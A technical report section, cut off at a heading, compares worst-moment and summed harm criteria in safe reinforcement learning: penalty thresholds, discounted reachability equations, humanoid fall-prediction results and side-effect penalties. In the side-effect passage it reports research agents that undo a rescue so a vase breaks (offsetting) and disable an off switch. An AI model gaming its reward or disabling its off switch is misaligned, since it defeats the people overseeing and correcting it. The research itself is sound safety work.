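Making the agent more patient helps only up to a point. For a one-second fall, the threshold drops from 6.9 at $\tau = 0.5$ to 4.3 at $\tau = 2$, then rises toward 6 as $\tau$ increases further. A patient robot counts in full the five points it will lose while crossing the shelf, which makes a quick fall more attractive. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalizing the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. If leaving the shelf counted as the failure and ended the run, a penalty of 5 would be enough for any length of fall and any level of patience, because the robot never loses more than five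 points by crossing the shelf. However, designers often don't know where the edge is.

The required penalty also depends on where the agent can earn its reward. In a second example, a satellite has to stay between a planet and the limit of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the satellite earns a reward only for resting at its target position, any positive penalty keeps it safe. If it earns 1 for being near the target at any speed, it can earn reward while flying past too fast to recover, and the penalty has to be 111. If it instead loses points for speed and for using its thruster, safe manoeuvres lose it points, and the penalty has to be 136.

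### Penalties without a discount

Late harm can be hard to deter even when nothing is discounted. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and starts two steps from a goal and one step from a dangerous state. If both states end the episode and the dangerous one has no extra penalty, the agent goes to the dangerous state because it loses 1 point instead of 2. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar chain of states to introduce the *Minmax penalty*, which is large enough to deter harm in undiscounted tasks that end in either success or failure.

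Their penalty depends on two properties of the task. The *diameter* $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* $\kappa$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For any two policies, take the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. $\kappa$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 when every action has a predictable result and approaches 0 as chance takes over. The penalty for failing has to exceed

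$$\frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D}{\kappa}.$$

The numerator is the most reward a safer policy could give up along the way, and dividing by $\kappa$ makes even a small reduction in the chance of failure worth that loss. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 50 and a controllability of 0.5, the threshold is 100.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, which is too strong. Suppose an agent in a corridor earns 1 on reaching a goal three steps away and loses 0.1 at each step before that. A penalty of 1 for failing is enough to make the agent prefer the goal to an adjacent dangerous state, although the formula gives a penalty of 3.3. The formula's penalty is always large enough, but many tasks need less.

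Computing $D$ and $\kappa$ exactly would require knowing how every policy turns out, so the agent's penalty for each failure is the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. In a small grid world with a lava pit, the learned penalty grew as the agent's movements became more random, and the agent took longer, safer routes. In a Safety Gym navigation task modified so that any collision ended the episode, the agent collided far less often over ten runs than agents trained with a cost budget of zero, though it earned less reward.

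The method treats every failure as equally bad and covers only failures that end the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest giving milder harms a fraction of the full penalty. The agent's behavior could then depend again on how much reward offsets a given harm, which a large penalty was meant to make irrelevant.

### Discounting the worst moment

The undiscounted safety equation has too many solutions, as the parked robot showed. Fisac and colleagues made the solution unique by mixing in the present harm:

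$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the *discounted safety Bellman equation*. Its update is a contraction, because neither the minimum nor the maximum can widen the gap between two guesses, and multiplying by $\gamma$ then narrows it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one update lowers a wrong guess of 5 for the parked robot to 4.93, and further updates bring it closer to −2.

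The equation can also be read in terms of chance. The episode ends now with probability $1-\gamma$, which makes the present moment the worst one, and otherwise continues, so that the worst moment is either now or later. This reading is exact if harm only rises, but otherwise the equation averages too early, as in the coin-toss example of the previous section. Suppose $h$ is 0, then −1, then +1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The episode reaches the failure, where $h$ is +1, with probability 0.81, so the expected worst value of $h$ is 0.81, but the equation gives 0.72.

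More seriously, discounting moves the zero level, which is supposed to mark the edge of the safe set. The discounted value averages the harm at the worst moment with the present harm, which is no larger, so it is never above the true safety value. Any error from discounting therefore makes a state look safer than it is.

The robot rolling toward the glass door shows this with an extreme discount factor of 0.5. The value is +1 at the door and 0.5 one metre away. Two metres away it is $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$, and three metres away it is about −1.1. The equation labels the robot as safe at two and three metres, although it is already sliding on the wet floor and can't stop. The ranking of actions is still correct here. At 4 metres, braking leads to −2 and rolling on leads to −1.1, so an agent that minimised the value would still brake. A safety filter checks only the sign,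 so it would let the robot roll on.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the same error appears further from the failure. Suppose $h$ is −1 until the agent fails and +1 from then on, and consider a doomed state, one from which failure is certain in exactly $k$ steps. Let $V_k$ be its discounted value. At the failure itself $V_0 = 1$, and before it

$$V_k = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 + V_k = \gamma\,(1 + V_{k-1}).$$

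Each step back multiplies $1 + V$ by $\gamma$. Since $1 + V_0 = 2$,

$$V_k = 2\gamma^k - 1.$$

This is negative once $\gamma^k$ falls below one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that happens at 69 steps, so under the equation every doomed state at least 69 steps from failure counts as safe. These values of $h$ are realistic, since in the humanoid tests by Chen and colleagues the harm signal for balance is −1 when the robot stands upright and +1 when it lies flat.

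Changing the scale of $h$ moves the limit. If $h$ is $-a$ before failure and $+b$ at it, the same steps give $V_k = (a+b)\gamma^k - a$, which is positive as long as

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{1}{\gamma^k} - 1.$$

If the designers keep the margin at −1 and raise the harm at failure to 10, the limit rises from 69 steps to 239. If the margin is −10 and the harm at failure is +1, the equation fails to detect an inevitable failure only 10 steps away. Multiplying the whole signal by a constant doesn't change the limit, which depends only on the ratio of the margin to the harm at failure.

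The right-hand side is the threshold of Thomas and colleagues for rewards between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a doomed state 10, 100 or 1,000 steps before failure can be recognised only if the harm at failure exceeds 0.1, 1.7 or 23,000 times the margin before it. The equations match because each step spent within the safety limit lowers the discounted value, just as each rewarded step before a crash offsets part of the penalty. Designers who use a discount have to choose the size of $h$ as carefully as they would choose a penalty, rather than only making it positive in the right places.

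### Raising the discount factor or shifting the signal

The simplest remedy is a discount factor closer to 1. With the original signal of −1 and +1, the limit rises from 69 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ to 693 at 0.999 and about 6,900 at 0.9999. But learning slows in proportion, so shrinking an error to a hundredth of its size takes about 4,600 updates at 0.999, compared with 459 at 0.99. A common compromise, which Fisac and colleagues used, is to start with a low discount factor and raise it during training. The solution approaches the true safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but if training stops at 0.99, the 69-step limit still applies.

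Akametalu and colleagues, whose *minimum discounted reward* formulation appeared in 2018, asked what exactly a designer should discount. One option is to multiply the harm signal by $\gamma^t$ and take the largest result. They rejected this because the signal can be negative. A discount is supposed to make later moments matter less, but shrinking −2 toward zero makes a later safe moment look worse than an earlier one. So they first shifted the signal to make it non-negative. With $L$ as the largest size that $h$ can take, their value for a trajectory is, in this report's notation,

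$$-L + \max_t \gamma^t\,(h_t + L).$$

Late harm now always counts for less, and the update is a contraction. But a doomed state in the example again has a value of $2\gamma^k - 1$, with $L = 1$, so the zero level is wrong in the same place. A larger $L$ makes this error worse. If the designers set $L$ to 10 as a precaution, the formula classifies a state as safe when certain failure is 10 or more steps away. Akametalu and colleagues present the method as a way to approximate the set of dangerous states from above and below, which is a more modest aim than finding its exact edge.

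El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the option that Akametalu and colleagues rejected. Multiplying $h$ by $\gamma^t$ changes its size but never its sign, so a breach stays positive however late it comes. They start from a value function that Choi and colleagues had proposed in control theory and derive its Bellman equation. For an agent that has to avoid failure, a one-step version is

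$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \gamma \min_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

The update contracts by a factor of $\gamma$, so learning can start from any guess. In the example, a doomed state $k$ steps from failure now has value $\gamma^k$, which is positive for every $k$. In numerical tests, the zero level of the new value function matched the one from classical reachability software.

Discounting this way loses the safety margin. An agent that stays safe forever has a value of zero, because even a comfortable margin of −2 shrinks toward zero as the agent looks further ahead. The parked robot's equation becomes $V = \max\{-2, \gamma V\}$, whose only solution is 0. A robot parked three metres from the door and one parked thirty metres away therefore get the same value.

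The exact sign may also be hard to learn. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 1,000 steps from certain failure has a value of about 0.00004, while a safe state has a value of 0. A neural network with errors of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish a safe state from one more than about 460 steps from failure. That limit is still much better than 69 steps. But the learned values have to be as precise as the mathematics assumes, and a filter that treats tiny positive values as noise would reintroduce the earlier error.

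### Looking many steps ahead at once

Chen and colleagues blame a different weakness of the discounted equation. Each update uses only one step of experience, so information about a failure moves back one step per update. If the agent falls at step 50, the estimate for the state at step 49 has to change first, then the estimate for step 48, and so on. Errors in the estimates spread back the same way. The alternative is to record the worst harm that followed each state, but this requires waiting for the run to end and gives noisy results.

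Their method, $\lambda$-Reachability, lies in between. For each training example, it draws a random number of steps $n$, with an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$, and finds the worst harm the agent met over those $n$ steps. With probability $\delta^n$, it also takes the current estimate for the state at the end of the stretch and keeps whichever is larger. Otherwise it ignores the estimate. The training target is

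$$y = \max\{h_t,\, h_{t+1},\, \ldots,\, h_{t+n-1},\, V(s_{t+n})\},$$

with the last term left out in the second case. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, the average stretch is 100 steps, so a single update can carry a warning back a long way.

The update contracts whenever $\delta$ is below 1. With $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$, it roughly halves the gap between two guesses, whereas the one-step update at $\gamma = 0.99$ removes 1 percent of it. Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as $\lambda$ approaches 1, even if $\delta$ stays fixed. In Fisac and colleagues' equation, a single parameter controls both stability and accuracy, so improving one harms the other. With two parameters, designers can keep $\delta$ fixed for stability and raise $\lambda$ for accuracy.

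At any $\lambda$ below 1, though, some of the old error remains. For the doomed state with $h$ at −1 and then +1, the exact solution with $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$ is

$$V_k = 2\,(0.99)^k\,(1 + 0.01k) - 1,$$

which turns negative at 167 steps instead of 69. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.999 would move the limit to about 800 steps, but the average stretch would then be 1,000 steps, so the designers would need recorded runs at least that long. In the experiments, no stretch was longer than 200 steps.

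Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They first trained a walking policy in simulation, then ran 2,048 copies of the robot for 1,000 steps each, with random disturbances that pushed some of them toward failure. They used this data to learn the worst future harm under the fixed policy. One task used flat ground, another had slopes and stairs, and in the third the robot also had to avoid 50-gram balls flying toward it. For the hardware tests, they trained the values in simulation and applied them to recordings of a real robot made while people pushed it or threw balls at it.

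In the table below, *warning time* is the share of the time before a failure that was still left at the first warning. *Missed danger* is the share of doomed states that the method labelled as safe. The one-step baseline uses Fisac and colleagues' equation, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. The last column shows results for a network trained directly on the worst harm in complete runs, which Chen and colleagues regard as a near-ideal reference rather than a practical method.

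| Task | Measure | $\lambda$-Reachability | One-step baseline | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat | Warning time | 99.98% | 22% | 99.99% |
| | Missed danger | 0.2% | 49% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough | Warning time | 98% | 22% | 99% |
| | Missed danger | 6% | 60% | 3% |
| Simulation, balls | Warning time | 99% | 23% | 99.7% |
| | Missed danger | 6% | 60% | 2% |
| Hardware, flat | Warning time | 81% | 62% | 84% |
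| | Missed danger | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Hardware, balls | Warning time | 74% | 14% | 80% |
| | Missed danger | 31% | 72% | 23% |

In simulation, the improvement is very large. Neither measure counts false alarms, so a monitor that always warned of danger would get perfect scores on both. But $\lambda$-Reachability didn't get its scores by constantly warning, because its average squared error on flat ground was also much lower, at 0.09 compared with 1.04. The researchers trained each method from a single random seed, though differences this large are unlikely to come from the seed alone.

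The gains on hardware were smaller, and only part of them came from the method. For these tests, Chen and colleagues gave $\lambda$-Reachability extra training terms that the baseline lacked, including one that directly rewarded correct labels of safe or unsafe. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 turns the method into one-step learning but keeps the extra terms. That version had a warning time of 74 percent on flat ground and 41 percent with the balls, compared with 62 and 14 percent for the baseline. So more than half of the gain in warning time on flat ground, and nearly half with the balls, came without looking further ahead.

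On flat ground, the real robot also did slightly better with $\lambda = 0.5$, an average stretch of two steps, than with 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that looking far ahead relies on a predictable future, and that noisy balance sensors make the future harder to predict. Longer stretches helped in the experiments with balls, where a motion-capture system tracked the balls along smooth paths.

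It would be natural to conclude from the simulations that discounting caused the baseline's failures. The *ablations*, in which the researchers changed one setting at a time, can't establish that. As $\lambda$ fell from 0.99 to 0.5 to 0, warning time on flat ground fell from 99.98 to 57 to 26 percent, close to the baseline's 22. Chen and colleagues describe the version with $\lambda = 0$ as one-step learning with $\gamma = 1$. But $\delta$ was still 0.99. With a stretch of one step, the method uses the current estimate with probability 0.99 and only the present harm otherwise, so on average its target is

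$$0.01\,h(s) + 0.99\max\{h(s), V(s')\}.$$

This is the equation of Fisac and colleagues with $\gamma = 0.99$. The version with $\lambda = 0$ therefore both learns one step at a time and discounts, as the baseline does. None of the tests combined one-step learning with no discount, or trained a one-step learner long enough to see where its values would settle.

Slow learning is probably the larger part of the explanation. Each method computed its targets from a delayed copy of its network, which moved 5 percent of the way toward the current network every ten training steps. Over 2,000 training steps, that is about ten full updates. A one-step learner could therefore propagate information about a failure back only about ten time steps, unless the network generalised it further. Discounting, by contrast, hides only failures that are at least 69 time steps away. At the real robot's control rate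 of 50 steps per second, that is about 1.4 seconds, and many falls may take less time.

Two of the other runs support the same conclusion. If harm only rises on the way to failure, and if we ignore the cap on the length of a stretch, swapping $\lambda$ and $\delta$ doesn't change the exact solution. A run with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.99$ and a run with $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.5$ should therefore both overlook failures at least 70 steps away. On flat ground, the run with short stretches had a warning time of 57 percent and missed 32 percent of doomed states, compared with 82 percent and 18 percent for the run with long stretches. Discounting can't explain that difference, but it may explain why the run with long stretches fell well short of the 99.98 percent that the method reached with both settings at 0.99.

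## What each criterion overlooks: duration, repetition and irreversible harm

Both criteria overlook some aspects of harm even without discounting. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's computers, and each step lasts one minute. One kind of mistake makes the patient records unavailable for a minute. Another erases them, and there is no backup. In the first minute the two mistakes are equally bad, because doctors can't open any records in either case. Let the harm be 5 for every minute that the records are unavailable.

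### How long a harm lasts

Suppose that in a 1,000-step episode, an outage causes a harm of 5 for one step, while erasing records with 900 steps left causes a harm of 5 at every remaining step. The worst-moment criterion scores both as 5, although the outage is brief and the loss is permanent. Adding up the harm over the episode distinguishes them, giving 5 for the outage and 4,500 for the erased records.

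But the sum distinguishes the two mistakes only if the designers apply a penalty for as long as the harm lasts. If they apply a penalty of 5 once, when the records become unavailable, both mistakes total 5. Even with a penalty for every minute, an agent that erases the records in the last minute of the episode also gets a total of 5. Letting the agent run forever fixes this, but then the designers usually need to discount later penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per minute, an outage of 459 minutes, less than eight hours, already has 99 percent of the total of a permanent one.

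The designers could instead account for permanence in the harm signal by setting $h$ to the harm per minute times the number of minutes it will last. The values of $h$ at the worst moments are then 5 and 4,500. This works under either criterion, as long as the larger number is counted only once in a sum. However, someone has to know at the time of the mistake how long its effects will last.

### Many small harms and one large one

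Suppose one plan leaks a patient's address at each of 1,000 steps, with a harm of 1 each time, and another leaks one psychiatric file, with a harm of 150. Their worst moments are 1 and 150, so the worst-moment criterion ranks the plan with a thousand leaks as better. That plan gets the same score as one that leaks a single address. Ganai and colleagues object to training on the worst moment for this reason, since an agent can accumulate an unlimited number of violations smaller than its largest one without changing its score.

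The sums are 1,000 and 150, so the single large leak is the better outcome under the summed criterion. That may be right when a thousand people have lost some privacy. But if a harm of 1 stands for a web page that loads a second late, 151 late pages still count as worse than the leaked file. Raising the file's harm value to 10,000 only raises the number of late pages needed to exceed it. In an episode with at most 1,000 late pages, any value above 1,000 makes the leak count as worse than all of them together, but that value also determines how much useful work the agent will give up to avoid a small risk of leaking the file.

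For leaks, designers could keep the worst-moment criterion and let $h$ be the total harm from leaks so far, which rises from 1 to 1,000. The criterion then caps a running total, as an anytime constraint does. This makes sense for leaks because nobody can take back a leaked address, but less sense for late pages, where the delay ends once the page loads.

Engineers who test control software have run into both problems. They search for inputs that make a system break its specification, and they score each test run by how close it came to doing so. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) describes two runs that had the same worst-moment score, although one was strictly worse than the other. Their additive scores differed. In another case, a large safety margin at the start of a run made the additive ranking wrong, while the worst-moment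 score ranked the runs correctly.

### When further harm is free

Designers often want to trade reward against the worst moment instead of setting a fixed limit. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft to land while keeping its top speed low. It maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t - c\,\max_t v_t\Big],$$

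where $v_t$ is its speed and $c$ is the price of a higher top speed. They used the conversion described earlier, which charges only for new records, so flying at any speed up to the current record was free.

Under the same objective, an agent that has caused one harm incurs no further penalty for others that are no worse. Suppose the penalty is 1 per unit of harm, and the hospital agent accidentally leaks a file with a harm of 6. Before the accident, it would have leaked such a file only for a reward above 6. Afterwards, it gains from leaking another one for a reward of 0.1. If the agent can tell that a harm of 6 is unavoidable later in the episode, leaks with a harm of up to 6 add no penalty from the start, because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of events.

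Nägele and colleagues compared spacecraft agents penalized for their top speed with agents penalized for the sum of their squared speeds. Across a range of penalty strengths, with five training runs for each, the agents penalized for top speed achieved a better balance between task reward and top speed. But only those agents had trained directly on top speed, the measure used in the comparison. The comparison doesn't show whether they spent longer flying fast.

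Measuring the worst moment only from the present state onward removes the agent's licence to repeat a harm. After the first leak, the worst moment still to come is 0 if the agent behaves well and 6 if it leaks again, so the second leak is penalised in full. Cui and Yu (2020) made this change in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing and Spectrum Access in Physical Layer*. Their agent passes data through a chain of radio relays, and the weakest link limits the speed of the whole route. If every choice is scored by the weakest link in the whole route, one bad link early on fixes the score, and the agent learns nothing from its later choices. They therefore scored each choice by the weakest link from that point onward.

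On 500 new simulated networks with three data flows each, the slowest flow averaged 0.62 megabits per second, compared with 0.35 for the best of six simple routing rules. None of those rules involved learning, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Routing for Heterogeneous Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same difficulty left its agent unable to learn. However, the formula printed for the remedy still uses the slowest link of the whole route.

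But an agent that looks only forward can abandon its own plan. In the example adapted earlier from Veviurko and colleagues, the steadier option has a lower expected worst moment than the gamble only because the agent first causes a harm of 6. Once that harm is in the past, a forward-looking agent ignores it and switches to the gamble.

The forward-looking value also stops discouraging further harm if the first harm persists. After the agent erases the records, $h$ stays at 5 whatever it does, so every action has a worst moment of at least 5, and further harms up to 5 again don't raise the value. Even a repairable harm can cause this. If a backup did exist but took two steps to restore, the records would still be missing in the next step whether or not the agent started the repair. Both choices would therefore have a safety value of 5, and the agent would have no reason to begin. The discounted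 safety equations don't break the tie, because the harm in the next state already sets the value. Summing harm does, because two more steps of harm add up to less than an endless outage. This is one reason why Ganai and colleagues switch to summed harm outside the safe set.

### Charging for lost options

Permanence can go into the step signal only if designers can recognise it, and they can't list every irreversible mistake in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for the options that an action destroys. At each step the agent receives

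$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a *baseline*, meaning the state that things would otherwise be in, $d$ measures the agent's departure from it, and $\beta$ sets the price. They chose a price over a ban because some tasks require irreversible steps. An agent can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

The simplest measure is 1 if the agent can no longer reach the baseline and 0 if it can. It has the same flaw as the worst moment, because the first broken vase brings the maximum penalty and the next 99 are free. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has cut itself off from:

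$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states. In a world without chance, $R(x; s)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $s$ and 0 if it can't. If there are 100 states, all reachable from the baseline, and the agent can now reach only 60, the penalty is 0.4.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, averaging over 20 training runs. In one world, a box blocked the way to a goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck, and a slightly longer route pushed it somewhere the agent could still move it. Neither route allowed an exact return to the starting position, so the simple measure penalized both equally and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

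The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. A more natural baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, but this led to an odder failure. In one test, a vase was about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earned 50 points for removing it. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the agent may be penalized for that difference at every step. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points, and then put it back so that it would break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

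Offsetting depended partly on a discount inside $R$. With a discount of 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97 instead of 1, so even a change the agent could undo carries a small penalty. The relative-reachability agent smashed the vase with this discount but left it intact without one. In the undiscounted case, the agent could still put the vase back at any time, so it had lost no options and had no penalty to avoid. When the measure counted gained options as well as lost ones, the agent smashed the vase with or without the discount.

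Penalizing a change for as long as it lasts can lead to offsetting, because it gives an agent a reason to undo its changes. This is good when the change is an outage but bad when it is the rescue of a vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step and penalizes each change once. With this baseline, the agent saved the vase under every version of the penalty. A one-time penalty normally can't distinguish a brief outage from a permanent loss, but this one can because it measures lost options, and only the permanent loss removes options for good. The disadvantage is that the penalty no longer rewards an agent for repairing damage later.

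The stepwise version of relative reachability passed all three tests. But the researchers chose $\beta$ separately for each penalty and each test, using a performance score that was hidden from the agent and already included safety. Designers who had such a score would have little need for a general penalty. In a fourth test, which used the starting-state and do-nothing baselines, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode early. With the do-nothing baseline, penalties that counted only lost options led the agent to disable the switch. With penalties that counted every change, the agent left the switch alone, but it had smashed the vase in another test. No measure passed all four tests with the do-nothing baseline.

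Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks. On a winding road, a car that does nothing crashes, so a driving agent judged against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small environments.

### Labelling the point of no return

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, use a yes-or-no label instead. Their method, PAINT, is for robots that practise on their own and sometimes get stuck, for example by pushing a mug out of reach. A state counts as irreversible if the robot can't get back from it without help. From the moment it enters one, the robot receives a constant reward slightly below the lowest that the task can give, so the value of entering is

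$$\frac{r_{\min} - \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A robot that stays out of such states gets at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. If its actions have predictable results, any positive $\varepsilon$ is therefore enough to make getting stuck the worse choice. The penalty starts at the point of no return, so it doesn't have to be larger when visible failure comes later.

People have to supply the labels, but they don't have to label every step. Once a state is irreversible, every later state is too, so a person only has to find the first irreversible state in a recording. They label the middle step, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About ten labels cover 1,000 steps. A neural network learns from the labels, and the robot stops and asks for help when the network predicts that the robot is stuck.

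In a simulated maze with trenches, PAINT used about 3,260 labels to cover all 200,000 states that the agent visited. Two simulated robots that moved objects asked for help 80 and 124 times, or roughly once every 25,000 steps, while earlier methods needed up to 15 times as much help. A simulated running cheetah, which gets stuck if it flips onto its back, needed about 750 resets. A version that received a label at every step needed a similar number of resets but used 3 million labels, while PAINT used about 8,700.

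These results show that people can mark permanence with little effort when it is easy to see. But the label has the same flaw as the simple measure of lost options, because it treats all irreversible states alike. It also depends on what the robot can do, so a mug the robot cannot retrieve may get the same label as erased records, even though a person could put the mug back in seconds and nobody can restore the records. In the maze, the network labelled every area away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the agent could have left, which happened to help by narrowing the search. Xie and colleagues also warn of the opposite error. If irreversible states first appear late in training, the network may not recognise them, and the robot may stay stuck for a long time before it asks for help.

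### Rules between the sum and the maximum

Designers can also change the totalling rule so that it responds to both severity and duration. A *power mean* raises each cost to a power $p$, averages the results over the $N$ steps of the episode, and takes the root:

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_t c_t^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks episodes of equal length in the same order as a sum. As $p$ grows, the result approaches the maximum. Two other options are to average the worst few percent of moments, or to cap the worst moment and set a budget for the total. The table applies these rules to the hospital examples in a 1,000-step episode. The last column uses a cap of 50 and a budget of 500.

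| Plan | Sum | Worst moment | Power mean, $p = 3$ | Average of worst 2% | Cap and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief outage: 5, for 1 step | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | allowed |
| Lasting outage: 5, for 900 steps | 4,500 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | over budget |
| Small leaks: 1, for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | over budget |
| Large leak: 150, once | 150 | 150 | 15 | 7.5 | over cap |

The power mean and the average of the worst 2 percent both rank the plans, from mildest to most harmful, as the brief outage, the small leaks, the lasting outage and the large leak. Neither original criterion gives this order.

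The power $p$ sets how much severity counts relative to duration. A harm that is $x$ times as severe counts as much as a milder one that lasts $x^p$ times as long. The large leak is 30 times as severe as the outage, and the lasting outage continues for $900 = 30^2$ steps, so the two tie at $p = 2$. Designers who choose $p = 3$ are deciding that the leak is worse, and few of them will have a principled reason to choose 3 rather than 2.

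The power mean works with the ordinary Bellman equation because designers can train the agent on the sum of $c^p$ without taking the root. Leaving out the root doesn't change how individual trajectories rank, but it makes the agent more averse to risk when outcomes are random. At $p = 3$, a 1 percent chance of harm 100 counts as much as a certain harm of about 21.5, although the expected harm is 1. The spacecraft experiment used a rule of this kind with squared speeds ($p = 2$), which controlled top speed less well than the maximum did.

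A closely related measure, $\log \sum_t e^{h_t}$, also accepts negative harm signals. Tang and colleagues show that, like a sum, it needs only one number to summarise the future. But duration adds little to it. Over 1,000 steps it can exceed the worst moment by at most $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, so whether repetition matters depends on the scale of $h$.

Averaging the worst 2 percent of moments is easier to explain, but it needs more memory. The agent has to remember the 20 worst harms so far, and the designers have to know the length of the episode to arrive at 20. The rule also ignores everything outside those 20 steps, so an outage of 20 minutes scores 5, the same as one of 900. There is a way to avoid the memory. For any threshold $z$, the quantity

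$$z + \frac{1}{20}\sum_t \max(0,\, c_t - z)$$

is an ordinary sum plus a constant, and its lowest value over all $z$ is exactly the average of the 20 worst costs. Designers can therefore search for the best $z$ while they train the agent. If outcomes are random, though, one threshold has to serve every episode, and the result is the average of the worst 2 percent of moments across all episodes together. A policy that concentrates its harm in a few terrible episodes then scores the same as one that spreads it evenly.

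Software testers have tried similar compromises with safety margins. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification* combines margins $x$ and $y$ for two satisfied requirements into $1/(1/x + 1/y)$. Margins of 3 and 6 give 2, which is less than either, and the smaller margin has more influence. If we applied the same formula to moments in time, a thousand moments with a margin of 1,000 would score 1, the same as a single moment with a margin of 1. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) uses averages to capture more of a run than its worst moment, and proves that a positive score still means the run met its specification and a negative score means it didn't. An ordinary average of $h$ has no such guarantee, because long safe stretches can cancel a breach.

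Some combinations of criteria lead to poor behavior. Tang and colleagues used several objectives to train agents to land a simulated spacecraft. Adding the largest reward to the discounted sum changed little, since a good landing scores well on both. Subtracting the variance of the rewards led the agent to keep the spacecraft in the air until the mission ended, because landing and crashing both bring unusually large rewards or penalties.

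The cap with a budget is the easiest of these rules to justify to outsiders, because each number has a plain meaning. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the cap applies to every step of every trajectory, so it is stricter than a budget on the average. Each limit has its own Bellman equation, so the agent has to learn two values. Ganai and colleagues extend their method to such combinations and give the strict limits priority over the budgets. But the rule only sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable, and it doesn't rank the three of the four plans in the table that it rejects. An agent with no acceptable option therefore needs another rule to choose the least bad one.

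## Experiments with simulated and robotic agents trained under each criterion

The comparison so far has mostly concerned the best possible policy under each criterion. Trained agents often fall short of that policy, and a criterion that ranks plans correctly may still be hard to learn from. Experiments can show how much this matters, but their results depend on how researchers score harm. Many report the average cost per episode, typically the number of steps in breach, which is a cumulative measure. Others report the share of episodes without any breach, which is a worst-moment measure. Each score favours agents trained on the same kind of measure.

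The two criteria agree when the budget is zero, so any difference between agents with that budget comes from how they learn. Several of the experiments below use a budget of zero.

### From learned values to trained policies

Ganai (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, traces how researchers built learned worst-moment values, like those of Fisac and colleagues, into the training of agents that also pursue reward. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes one such agent. Inside the safe set, the agent maximises reward on the condition that the worst future harm is at most zero, and outside the set it minimises the worst future harm. Training enforces the condition with a weighted penalty on harm, as the Lagrangian method does, but a neural network sets a separate weight for each state. The weight should settle at a low level in states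 where the agent can stay safe and climb in states where it can't.

Ganai and colleagues compared this worst-moment agent with their own, RESPO, which minimises the discounted sum of costs outside the safe set. In one simulation, an object moved along a line, and the agent could change the object's speed by at most 0.5 per unit of time. Its position and speed both had to stay between −5 and 5, with a cost of 1 outside those limits and 0 inside. Both agents started with the object inside the limits but already certain to leave them. RESPO brought the object back into the safe set, and the worst-moment agent did not.

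The flat cost explains much of this. Suppose the object is at position 4 and moving outward at a speed of 2. Even with full braking, it will reach position 8. Since any breach costs 1, every course of action has a worst-moment cost of 1, and braking scores no better than speeding up. Braking does score better under a summed cost, because every step out of bounds adds to the total. Ganai and colleagues chose the flat cost to emphasise how often a limit is broken. If the cost had equalled the size of the breach, the worst-moment agent would at least have had a reason to brake, since braking limits the breach to 3.

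### Replacing the maximum with a sum

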